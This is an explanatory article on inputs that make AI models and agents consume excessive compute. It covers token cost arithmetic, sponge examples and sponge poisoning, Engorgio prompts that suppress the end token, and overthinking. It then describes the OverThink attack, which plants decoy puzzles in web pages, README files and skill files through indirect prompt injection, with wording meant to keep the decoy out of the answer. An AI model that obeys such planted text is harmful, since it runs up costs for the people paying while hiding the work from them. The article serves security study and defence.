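# Inputs that make AI models and agents burn unbounded compute, and how systems should refuse them

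## What unbounded compute means for a model and for an agent

An AI system consumes unbounded compute when it keeps working and nothing in its own operation guarantees that it will stop. People also use the phrase more loosely for any run that uses far more compute than its task warrants. Sometimes an attacker causes the waste by writing an input that makes a language model produce an enormously long answer, or by planting text on a web page that sets the model reasoning about an irrelevant puzzle. Often there is no attacker, as when a program that relies on a language model retries a broken step all night. The remedies are to set limits in the surrounding software and to have the model stop, ask or decline at the right moment. Both are hard to get right because some tasks deserve hours of work, and from the outside, progress on a hard proof can look much like a futile attempt.

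### Tokens, tools and the loop

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words, and providers bill by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The model writes one token at a time, predicting each from all the text before it, including the tokens it has just written, as Xu and Parhi explain in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). Reading is faster because the whole input is available at the start and the model can process it in parallel. This difference is a large part of why output costs more. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's product page for a competing model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the same prices.

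Many models also write *reasoning tokens* to work through a problem before answering. The user sees only a summary of these tokens, or nothing, but the provider bills them at the output rate. According to tianpan.co (2026), an engineer's blog, an answer with 500 visible tokens can be billed as 2,000 or 3,000, and long analyses routinely reach 8,000 to 16,000. These are one practitioner's estimates, and the ratio surely varies with the model and the question.

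The *context window* is the most text a model can process at once, including both input and output. A model keeps no memory between calls, so all the information needed for a task has to go into the window again on each call.

A *tool* is a function the model can use, such as a web search or a shell command. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. An *agent* is a model running in this loop, reading results and choosing its next step. Each pass through the loop is a *turn*. An agent can also start *sub-agents* to do parts of its task. Anthropic reports that in its own tests Fable 5.2 could work on loosely specified engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, or even more than a thousand.

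### What ends a run

A single generation always ends, usually because the model produces an end marker, and otherwise because it reaches the provider's output limit or fills the context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and an output limit of 128,000 tokens for the model of that name. At $50 per million output tokens, the longest possible answer to a short question costs $6.40. That may be far more than the question was worth, but anyone can calculate it in advance.

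An agent's loop normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool. If the model calls a tool every turn, a simple harness still has a crude limit, because the context grows until it fills the window. The provider then rejects the next request and the session stalls, as Docker explains in the guide to its own agent software.

Developers have good reasons to remove the limit that the context window puts on a job's length, since long, useful jobs reach it too. The usual method is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary. Docker's agents do this by default once they have used an estimated 90% of the window, and OpenAI offers a version that its servers trigger at a token threshold. *Automatic Context Compaction* (Navid, 2025) presents the benefit as letting a task continue from the summary past the window's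 limit.

A process is bounded here if someone can name, before it starts, a number of tokens that it cannot exceed. A single generation is bounded, but an agent that shortens its own history and continues is unbounded unless somebody adds a *cap*, a limit that the harness or provider enforces whatever the model does. A *budget* is the amount of tokens, money, time or steps allowed for a task, and it is not enforced unless a cap backs it. Even an unbounded run stops eventually, if only because the account runs out of money or an engineer notices and stops it.

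*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides wasteful generation into two kinds. In "overthinking", the text stays on the task and would stop normally but is much longer than necessary. In "unbounded drift", the model has fallen into repetition or self-extension and is no longer moving toward a stop. This use of "unbounded" is a little looser than the strict sense, in which drift within a single generation is still bounded because the output limit ends it.

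### What a run costs

For a provider that charges by the token, the bill for a run is

cost = (input price × tokens read) + (output price × (answer tokens + reasoning tokens)) + tool fees.

The number of turns does not appear in this formula, yet it dominates the result, because every turn reads everything that came before. If the context starts at *S* tokens and each turn adds *a* more, the first turn reads *S*, the second *S* + *a*, the third *S* + 2*a*, and *n* turns together read

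*nS* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

When an agent rereads its whole context on every turn, the reading due to tokens added on earlier turns grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 2,000 a turn reads 190,000 tokens over 10 turns and 10.9 million over 100, about 57 times as much for ten times the turns.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores a processed version of earlier text and charges less to reuse it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for thirty minutes and $0.40 per million to read it back, a twentieth of the normal input price. If each token is stored once and read from the cache on every later turn, the costs in the example are as follows.

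| Turns | Tokens read | Reading cost, no cache | Reading cost, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $1.52 | $0.34 |
| 50 | 2,950,000 | $23.60 | $2.22 |
| 100 | 10,900,000 | $87.20 | $6.36 |

That saving narrows the cost gap between ten turns and a hundred from 57-fold to about 18-fold. The squared term remains, with a smaller coefficient. The discount also expires. Anthropic's cheaper cache lasts five minutes and its more expensive one an hour, so an agent waiting for a slow tool may pay full price for its whole history when it resumes. Some providers also charge higher rates for long prompts. OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates on GPT-6 Astra for prompts above 272,000 tokens, which this example would reach at its 133rd turn, whereas Anthropic charges the same rate for recent models across a window of a million tokens.

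Compaction makes the total cost grow linearly with the number of turns instead of quadratically. If the harness cuts the history back to 10,000 tokens after every hundred turns, each further hundred turns costs another $87, or about $6 with caching, excluding the price of the summaries. This makes a long job much cheaper, but its total cost still has no upper limit.

In short sessions, output costs more than input. Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. It costs $0.705, more than half of which is for output. In the hundred-turn run above, if the model wrote 500 of each turn's 2,000 tokens, output would cost $2, compared with $87.20 for uncached input.

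Tool fees tend to be small compared with the cost of reading what the tools return. A web search costs a cent at either company, plus the tokens in the results, and OpenAI rents out a container for running code at between $0.03 and $1.92 per twenty minutes. Anthropic charges no fee for fetching a page, but it estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper comes to about 125,000 tokens, and those tokens stay in the context. If such a paper arrives on the tenth turn of the hundred-turn run, the model rereads it on each of the remaining ninety turns. That adds 11.25 million tokens, more than the rest of the run combined, without adding a turn.

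Sub-agents multiply all of this because each has its own context and loop. A thousand sub-agents, each running the hundred-turn example with caching and 500 tokens of output per turn, would cost roughly $8,400 in total.

### The amplification factor

Researchers can compare attacks by their *amplification factor*, which is the cost of a run under attack divided by the cost of the same run without it. An attack that raises the cost of an answer from two cents to forty has a factor of 20.

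The factor depends heavily on what is measured. An attack that stretches the ten-turn run into the hundred-turn one multiplies turns by 10 and tokens read by 57. At 500 output tokens a turn, it multiplies the bill by about 52 without caching and by about 15 with it. A factor is therefore hard to interpret without its unit. It also doesn't show the absolute amount, since a one-cent answer multiplied by 100 costs a dollar.

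The factor also doesn't account for how much work the attacker does. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the underlying flaw as one that lets an adversary make a product consume excessive resources without doing equivalent work. The imbalance is very large for a planted web page, because someone writes it once and every agent that reads it uses excessive compute.

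### Denial of service, denial of wallet, and who pays

*Denial of service* is an attack that makes a system slow or unavailable to its users. *Denial of wallet* is an attack that runs up the victim's metered bill while the service stays up. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), covers both. The same input can do either, depending mostly on how the victim pays for computing.

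Under a flat subscription, the user pays the same however long the model works, and the provider bears the extra cost, which it limits with usage caps. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud vendor, says the higher ChatGPT plans include GPT-6 Astra at no extra charge, up to a weekly or monthly number of messages. A subscriber whose agent gets stuck in a loop loses time and uses up some of that allowance, but doesn't pay more.

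With metered access, the account holder pays. That is usually the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation whose instructions and money it acts on, rather than whoever wrote the text it reads. When a company offers a public chatbot, strangers can spend the company's money by using it. The FinOps Foundation, a body for people who manage technology spending, warns that token costs can grow faster than the controls on them. In its 2026 survey, 98% of respondents managed AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier. The distinction between subscriptions and metered access is also becoming less clear, as OpenAI now publishes token rates for use inside ChatGPT.

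An organisation that runs a model on its own machines has already paid for most of its computing. A wasted token uses some electricity and takes a slot that another user could have had, so the damage is queues and timeouts, which is denial of service rather than denial of wallet. If the machines belong to a cloud that adds capacity automatically, wasted tokens increase the bill again. Overload can also happen without an attack. Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in January 2025, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of how much computing its reasoning would need together saturated the available capacity and disrupted the service.

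### From hash tables to a ranked risk

The idea is older than language models. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) showed how to exploit the gap between a program's typical and worst-case running times. Its main target was the hash table, a structure programs use to look things up quickly. A hash table spreads entries across many buckets, so inserting *n* of them normally takes time proportional to *n*. An attacker who can predict which bucket each entry will go into can choose entries that all land in the same one. Each insertion then has to scan all the earlier entries, so the total time grows with *n*², as it does for an agent that re-reads its history at each step.

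When Crosby and Wallach fed such entries to the programming language Perl, a job that should have taken two seconds took almost two hours. They also attacked a server running Bro, a system that watches networks for intruders, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. After six minutes, the server was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic. The software ran very slowly, but it ran as written and did not crash.

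"Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks" recommends protecting hash tables with a better algorithm, a family of hash functions whose collisions an attacker cannot predict. It also describes a simpler defense already in use, a limit on work. Dan Bernstein's DNS cache, which stores the addresses of internet domains, stopped after following a chain for 100 entries and treated the lookup as a miss. Only the limit carries over easily to language models. A hash table's slow case is an accident of design that a programmer can remove, but a model's long answer is sometimes what the question needs.

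Zhang and colleagues trace the history from there through work on neural networks around 2020 and 2021 to attacks on reasoning models and agents. The neural-network work included *sponge examples*, inputs that make a network use as much energy or time as possible. OWASP first released its top ten risks for language-model applications in 2023, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* records. The list included denial of service, which the 2025 edition widened into "unbounded consumption" and ranked tenth. The 2026 edition, published in August, ranks it sixth (OWASP, 2026).

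The 2026 text also shifts the emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the document. The account describes how attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". The entry lists reasoning models and chains of tools among the factors that multiply the cost of one input, and it no longer treats a limit on the number of requests as sufficient.

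Unbounded consumption's climb from tenth to sixth in the OWASP ranking probably reflects a change in what practitioners worry about, and is weaker evidence about how often these attacks happen. OWASP compiled 7,714 real incidents for this edition, but gave them a quarter of the weight and a vote of practitioners the other three quarters. The incidents did not strongly contradict the vote on unbounded consumption; Invicti names only prompt injection and misinformation as risks on which the two sharply disagreed. The category also emphasizes attacks, and all six example scenarios in the 2025 entry begin with an attacker. But a loop can run up a bill in the same way without being attacked, and engineers have recorded runaway bills that involved no attacker.

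## Inputs that make a network work harder or write without end

Before the cost of running agents became a concern, researchers were already studying how an attacker could slow down a translator or image classifier with a single input. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that a network can use very different amounts of time and energy on two inputs of the same size. They called inputs built to exploit that gap "sponge examples". The equal size matters because anyone can make a network work harder by sending it more text, and a service can refuse text that is too long.

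### Fewer zeros or more tokens

Some specialised chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and some sponge inputs reduce that saving. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying stored weights by *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A common component called a ReLU turns every negative activation into zero. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a measurement that 44% of a network's operations, on average, involve a zero. An input that produces fewer zeros leaves the chip with fewer multiplications to skip. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros, so these inputs only work against hardware that does.

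Other sponge inputs increase the number of tokens. In Shumailov and colleagues' example, the 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" is 4 tokens. One typing error raises that to 7, and a 16-character string of fragments that the vocabulary lacks can reach 16. An input can also make the translation longer. Each extra output token needs another pass through the network, and the effects of input length and output length multiply.

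The team found such inputs with a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random inputs, measures how much energy or time each one uses, and keeps the tenth that used the most. It then combines parts of those inputs, changes a few words or pixels at random, and repeats. An attacker who can time the replies can do this without knowing the network's internals. For images, an attacker who has access to the internals can instead use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the activations, to increase the activations in every layer at once. This doesn't work directly on text because a word can't change by a small amount.

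The paper's abstract reports that sponge examples frequently increase language models' energy use and latency 30-fold. The paper's detailed measurements vary widely, with 30-fold at the top of the range. The table shows energy use on a graphics processor as a multiple of the energy used for natural text of the same length.

| Task | Characters | Random text | Sponge input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× |
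| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 50 | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× |
| Translating English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× |
| Translating English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× |
| Translating English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× |

Only four of the paper's thirteen combinations of task and length show more than a 25-fold increase, and three of those are for translation. Shumailov and colleagues attribute most of the increase to longer token sequences rather than to fewer zero activations. On the pronoun task, random characters got halfway to the sponge result without any search.

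They also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service with 50-character inputs, knowing nothing about its design. Natural text took 1 millisecond on average, and over four runs the search found inputs that took up to 6 seconds. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The 6,000-fold ratio is so high largely because the baseline is so small, a general problem that Gu and colleagues warn about, but six seconds for one short line is still a serious slowdown. The experiments took around 200,000 queries.

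### Plain images, poisoned training and spiking networks

Image classifiers were much harder to attack. They usually resize every picture to the same dimensions and return one label, so an attacker can only reduce the number of zeros in the computation, which raised energy use by 1 to 3%. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that also found an increase of no more than about 3% and could not reproduce the original results.

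Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, worked out why the zeros disappear. They noticed that the images with the fewest zeros, whether sponge inputs or ordinary photographs, had large areas of flat color. A network's early layers respond to patterns, so on a flat surface their responses cluster tightly around zero. The next step, batch normalisation, shifts and rescales each response *x* by amounts fixed in training. The response then survives the ReLU only if

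*x* > *μ* − *β*√(*v* + *ε*)/*γ*,

where *μ* and *v* are the mean and variance recorded during training, *β* and *γ* are a learned shift and a positive learned scale, and *ε* is a tiny constant. In common networks this threshold is more often negative than positive. A tight cluster around zero therefore tends to pass whole, whereas the responses to a textured image spread widely and many of them fall below the threshold.

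On ResNet-18, a standard small classifier, natural images made an average of 59.2% of activations nonzero. The original gradient method raised this share, called the activation density, to 67.2%, and nearly uniform images, which take almost no computation to make, raised it to 71.0%. A hundred ordinary photographs chosen for their density reached 68.0%, so an attacker could simply send photographs. Even making every activation nonzero would raise the count on that network only about 1.7-fold over natural images. Müller and Quiring came close to the original densities when they rebuilt the 2020 attacks, so the failed replication may have more to do with how density translates into energy.

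*Sponge poisoning* puts the weakness into the network during training, and from then on every ordinary input costs more. Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who pays someone else to train a network and checks the accuracy of what comes back. The attacker trains it to minimise

prediction error − *λ* × (number of nonzero activations),

where *λ* sets the strength of the attack and a small share of the training examples is enough for the second term. A plain count gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow, so each activation *φ* contributes *φ*²/(*φ*² + *σ*) instead. With a small *σ*, this is 0 when *φ* is zero and close to 1 otherwise. The sum rewards many small activations, whereas the original sponge objective rewards large ones, which conflicts with the usual penalty on large weights.

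Gu and colleagues report that an attacker who controlled 5 to 15% of the training updates raised energy use on a simulated chip up to about 1.57-fold, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points. A customer who tests only accuracy would miss this. Measuring energy on clean inputs should catch it unless the attacker tunes the attack to stay under the customer's specified energy limit, which Cinà and colleagues show how to do.

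Spiking neural networks depend even more on inactive neurons to save energy. Their neurons communicate in brief pulses, and on chips designed for them a neuron that doesn't fire uses almost no energy, which makes these networks attractive for battery-powered sensors. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) increased the number of pulse-driven operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 by tailoring a change to each input. The network's answer stayed the same on at least 98% of inputs. But the tailoring is slow, and an attacker would have to do it between the sensor and the network for every reading. A single reusable pattern, which takes about a minute to compute in advance, increased operations by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24. The paper estimates energy use from a published figure for energy per operation and doesn't measure it on a chip.

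### Networks that vary their own workload

A *multi-exit* network saves work by stopping early on easy inputs. It has small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers, and when one of them is confident enough, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, altered images imperceptibly to keep the intermediate classifiers' confidence low, pushing each one's output towards equal probability for every label. Their attack, DeepSloth, removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of exiting early. A single alteration applied to all images removed 5 to 45%.

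Standard adversarial attacks, which are designed to cause wrong answers, often make a network do less computation. One such attack cut a network's accuracy from 89% to 10% and made it exit sooner, because the network assigned high confidence to its wrong answers.

DeepSloth's headline latency figure, 1.5 to 5 times, compares the increase in latency with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image, not with the normal running time, as Gu and colleagues point out. In the set-up behind the figure, a small device handles easy images and passes the rest to a server. Average latency rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on one dataset (22-fold) and from 7.4 to about 11 on the other (1.5-fold). At most, the attack forces the whole network to run, so the slowdown depends mostly on how much time the early exits were saving.

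Object detectors also do more work on some pictures than on others. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and a filter compares them to remove duplicates. One attack that Gu and colleagues describe added phantom objects and raised the number of candidate boxes 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, but total processing time rose only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. An independent test of four such attacks found that they failed when the detector's version or size changed, and that successive releases passed fewer boxes to the filter. Published figures for these attacks probably overstate their effect on a detector the attacker hasn't studied.

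### Suppressing the end of the text

Most of the variation in a language model's compute comes from the length of its output. The model ends its output by generating an *end-of-text token*, which has some probability at every step, like any other token. Suppose, for simplicity, that this probability is constant. If it is 1 in 300, answers average 300 tokens and only about 3% of them reach 1,024. If an input lowers it to 1 in 10,000, about 90% of answers reach that length.

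*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for prompts that make a model keep writing. The method lowers the end token's probability, summed over all positions in the text. A second term in the objective favours text to which the model assigns high probability, so that the long continuation follows reliably from the prompt. Because tokens are discrete, the search adjusts a table of probabilities over possible tokens, then reads a 32-token prompt off it. The search needs access to the model's internals, and the prompts don't have to make sense.

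Engorgio prompts made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times longer on 13 open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. Samantha, a chat model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, averaged 314 tokens on normal prompts and 3,952 on Engorgio prompts. But the attack works less well on these chat models at higher temperatures, which make a model choose less likely tokens more often. On another model, StableLM, the share of outputs that reached the limit fell from 98% at a temperature of 0.1 to 33% at 0.7.

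The method is also less effective on newer models. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three newer reasoning models, where it made outputs only 1.2 to 3.6 times longer. The paper's own attack, which lengthens the model's reasoning instead of targeting the end token, made outputs from about 1.7 to 31.5 times longer, depending on the model and the questions.

The attack can come from someone other than the person writing the prompt. *DRAINCODE* (2026) describes an attack through the existing code that a coding assistant retrieves for reference. In one example, the model wrote two correct lines and then added unnecessary code until it hit its output limit. The effect was weaker when the attacker had no access to the model's internals. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) targets models that read images and tries to trap them in endless loops by exploiting how parts of speech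 affect the probability of the token that ends the output.

### Running on without an attacker

Dong and colleagues' control tests show that models can also write until they reach the output limit on ordinary inputs. LLaMA-2-7B did so on 69% of normal inputs with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and LLaMA-30B on 12% with a limit of 2,048. Both are base models, trained only to continue text. Seven models with further training on example answers reached the limit on 0 to 6% of normal inputs. They may have learned when to stop because the example answers end.

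Run-on text can be a loop, in which the model repeats the same phrase or paragraph. The usual explanation is that the model's own output becomes part of the text it predicts from, and in its training text, a pattern that has already repeated tends to continue. Each copy therefore makes another copy more likely and the end token, which would break the pattern, less likely. Always choosing the most likely token makes the loop harder to leave, because leaving requires an unlikely one. Even a long, harmless list of similar items could start a loop. Dong and colleagues counted outputs that reached the limit but didn't separate loops from other long text, so their numbers don't show how common loops are.

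### A long document that somebody wants

Suppose someone writes a twenty-word request for a 60,000-word manual that they intend to use. The manual would be about 80,000 tokens long and cost $4 at GPT-6 Astra's output price, 160 times as much as a 500-token answer. On cost alone, this request looks worse than almost any attack described so far.

Gu and colleagues' definition would exclude the request for a manual. It covers inputs that cause much more internal work than harmless inputs of the same size and settings, but not requests that are naturally demanding. They also say each input should be compared with others for the same kind of task and of similar normal length. This manual takes about as much computation as other manuals, so its amplification factor is close to 1. The extra code in the *DRAINCODE* example is different because it did nothing for the person who asked for code.

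However, the wording of the request doesn't settle the matter. A stranger could send the same twenty words to a company's public chatbot and never read the result. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used plain-text prompts that draw long answers as part of an attack on model servers. A direct request might not have achieved much in 2024. When Dong and colleagues asked their seven tuned models for longer output, six wrote less than they did on normal inputs. Those models were small, and a current one that can write 128,000 tokens in a single answer would probably write more when asked.

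The same request for the manual can therefore be a sponge if the person paying for it doesn't want it, but not if they do. A model can't always distinguish the two cases from the text alone.

### What an output limit prevents

An output limit prevents an endless answer, but a limit high enough for the manual still allows a lot of waste. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, an answer that should have taken 500 can grow 256-fold. The user may also pay for all those tokens without getting a usable answer. In one of Miao and colleagues' tests, a model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 92.5% to 16.4%. They attribute such drops mainly to outputs that hit the limit before giving a valid answer.

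A limit's effect also depends on what it counts. Gu and colleagues distinguish capping the work that enters a compute-heavy stage from capping the results that leave it. A detector that reports at most ten objects may still have compared thousands of boxes. A language model does a step of work for each token, so a cap on all tokens limits the number of steps, but a cap on only the visible answer would not limit hidden reasoning. Neither cap reduces the computation per step, which sponge poisoning and early-exit attacks increase.

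One user's long answers delay other users less than the early papers suggested. Modern servers use *continuous batching*, which means they process several requests together and admit a new one as soon as any finishes. Wang and colleagues found that even when 50 to 75% of requests were attacks designed to produce very long outputs, normal users waited only about 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token. Miao and colleagues used the same server software, vLLM, and saw that wait at least double when 10% of requests were attacks. Memory probably explains much of the difference. The server keeps data for every token of every unfinished answer. Wang and colleagues assume there is spare memory when they explain why other users are protected, but memory use rose sharply in Miao and colleagues' test.

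Wang and colleagues then attacked the memory directly. They filled it with long answers and added just enough requests to make the server keep pausing and restarting work, which increased the wait for a first token by 75 to 742 times. A limit on each answer doesn't prevent this, because many answers within the limit can still fill the memory together.

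## Inputs that inflate a model's reasoning

*Overthinking* is reasoning that continues past the point where it improves the answer, and models do it on ordinary questions. An *overthinking attack* is an input that someone plants to inflate a model's reasoning, usually while leaving its answer correct. Ordinary overthinking stays on the user's question, while a model under attack often uses most of its tokens on something the user never asked about.

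### Overthinking without an attacker

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how far models reason past a correct answer. They split each model's reasoning into steps, cut it off after each one, and added a fixed phrase that makes the model answer immediately. The model had reasoned enough at the first step where this answer was correct, and every later step counts as overthinking. Overthinking is "verbose" if the final answer is still correct and "harmful" if it is wrong.

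On the AIME 2025 competition mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3 wrote 372 steps on average, although it could give a correct answer after about 30. It got 58.3% of the problems right. Stopping at the first correct answer every time would have raised that to 91.7%, so on a third of the problems the model reached the right answer but did not end with it.

The 91.7% is an upper bound, because nobody can stop at the first correct answer without already knowing it. With hundreds of cuts per problem, it also counts answers that the model tried briefly and had no good reason to prefer. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main explanation, since harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where a lucky guess is easier. They also tried ending the run once the answer had stayed the same for two steps, which requires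 no answer key. On questions about images, this cut the average reasoning from 17 steps to 5, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%.

Models also reason for longer when a question has no answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li et al., 2025) removed a necessary fact from questions that had exactly one valid answer. For 582 school-level word problems, this meant deleting one number from each. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 1,226 tokens on the complete problems and 3,246 on the incomplete ones, 2.6 times as many. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 384 to 1,516, a factor of 3.9. GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, used about 200 tokens on both.

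The reasoning models had usually noticed the problem. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question was solvable in 95.5% of its responses, on average at about the second step, yet it pointed out the gap and declined to answer only 16.5% of the time. After expressing doubt, the models reread the question, tried out assumptions and guessed at what the user had meant. GPT-4o declined 46.9% of the time. OpenAI's o1 declined 55.7% of the time, so long reasoning doesn't always stop a model from declining. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. But a missing number, which can easily be an honest mistake, is enough to inflate reasoning two- to fourfold.

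Token count isn't a reliable measure of overthinking, particularly for agents. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines overthinking as an agent's tendency to rely on its own predictions instead of acting and looking at the result. In the study, a language model scored agents' attempts to fix real software bugs from 0 to 10 for overthinking. It gave high scores to agents that kept planning without acting, issued several commands without waiting for the results, or gave up because they predicted failure.

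o1 scored 2.77 on this scale at low reasoning effort and 2.43 at high effort. The paper describes the low-effort score as 35% higher, but these averages differ by only 14%, and individual scores varied by about 3 points around them, so the size of the effect is doubtful. Still, the low-effort runs didn't overthink less by this measure, and they fixed fewer bugs (21.0% against 29.1%). A monitor that only counts tokens would miss an agent that gives up after a few hundred tokens because it predicted that a test would fail and never ran it.

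### Decoy problems in the material a model reads

The best-known overthinking attack is OverThink, which Kumar, Roh and colleagues first described in *OVERTHINK* (February 2025) and have since extended to coding agents and newer models. It targets applications that answer questions using outside material, such as chatbots that read web pages or coding agents that read other people's repositories. The attacker adds a *decoy*, a harmless-looking problem that takes a lot of reasoning, to one of those sources. This is a form of *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone other than the model's principal hides instructions in material the model reads.

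The attacker must be able to edit a source and query the target model or a similar one, but needs no access to the model's internals. Kumar and colleagues assume the user pays a flat fee or nothing, so the extra cost falls on the application's developer.

Let *R*(*q*, *z*) be the number of reasoning tokens the model spends on a question *q* with outside material *z*, and let *A*(*q*, *z*) be its answer. The attacker looks for altered material *z*\* that

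maximises E[*R*(*q*, *z*\*)] subject to *A*(*q*, *z*\*) ≈ *A*(*q*, *z*).

The expectation E averages over runs, because the same input produces reasoning of different lengths on different runs. The condition on the answer makes the attack hard to notice, because a user whose chatbot has solved a decoy still gets a normal, correct reply, perhaps after a longer wait. An Engorgio prompt, by contrast, produces pages of visible text.

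A harder decoy problem doesn't necessarily make a model reason longer. Kumar and colleagues gave several kinds of problem to o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a sudoku, 8,923 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 1,464 on questions about quantum physics.

The proposed explanation is that a sudoku has many small steps, each of which the model can check against the rules. When a check fails, the model goes back and tries something else, which uses more tokens. If a model can't check a step in a proof, it is less likely to go back. This is plausible but still a hypothesis, and the size of the gap depends on the model. o1 used 3.3 times as many tokens on the sudoku as on the olympiad problem, while DeepSeek-R1 used only 1.4 times as many. If the explanation is right, current models that can check their own olympiad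 proofs should use more tokens on them than these older models did.

Most of the experiments use a different decoy, a Markov decision process, which has the same property. This is a textbook model of choices with uncertain outcomes and rewards, and solving one by hand takes many rounds of simple arithmetic. The researchers had a language model write variations and kept those that led to the most reasoning over repeated runs.

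The planted text must also give the model a reason to solve the decoy without mentioning it in the answer. In one failed attempt, the model wrote that the task looked inappropriate and might be trying to make it do something unusual. Some versions of the text work on any page. Others tie the decoy closely to the page's subject, so removing the decoy may also remove facts the user needs.

### What a decoy costs

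Kumar and colleagues tested the general-purpose version on nine models with three sets of questions. FreshQA has factual questions with long Wikipedia articles, SQuAD has questions with short passages, and MuSR has reasoning problems based on invented stories. The table gives average reasoning tokens for o1, with ratios recalculated from the token counts.

| Questions | No attack | With decoy | Ratio |
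|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 12.5 |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46.5 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 5.9 |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10.2 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6.4 |

The decoy adds 6,400 to 7,300 tokens in every row, so the 46-fold increase on SQuAD is mostly due to its small baseline.

The attack, which plants only about 340 tokens of text, increases the total cost by a smaller factor than it increases reasoning, especially when the model has a lot to read. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, o1's token counts on FreshQA would cost 8 cents a question without the attack and 35 cents with it, about a fourfold increase. On SQuAD, the cost would rise from 0.9 cents to 30 cents, or 34-fold.

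The effect varied widely across other models. Grok's reasoning model used more than 10,000 tokens under attack on every set of questions, while DeepSeek-R1 used only 1.4 to 2 times its normal amount on the MuSR stories. The highest MuSR ratio was 12, for o4-mini on object placement. The paper appears to have swapped o4-mini's unattacked counts for FreshQA and SQuAD, since the stated ratios of 9 and 36 only make sense if the two are switched.

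Accuracy mostly changed by only a few percentage points, which is what the attacker wants. However, Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, and Grok fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD. Each test had only 50 to 100 questions, so some of these changes are probably noise.

Decoys written for a particular page can inflate reasoning further. The strongest version raised GPT-5's reasoning to 15,500 tokens on FreshQA. The paper reports this as a 27.7-fold increase, which matches the unattacked figure of 560 tokens in its text, but its table gives 640, which would make the increase 24-fold. The same version raised DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about 23-fold, but the attack was easier to notice because the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 80% and its answers more often included material from the decoy.

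### Coding agents, transfer and newer models

Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in material that coding agents read, including README files, source code and *skill files*, which contain reusable instructions for a type of task. The decoys worked best in skill files. The agents wrote small programs, such as a blackjack game, that passed all their tests.

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens | Output tokens |
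|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 → 795 (4.3×) | 2,657 → 9,929 (3.7×) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 622 (2.8×) | 2,495 → 10,545 (4.2×) |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 9,175 (12.7×) | 182 → 389 (2.1×) |

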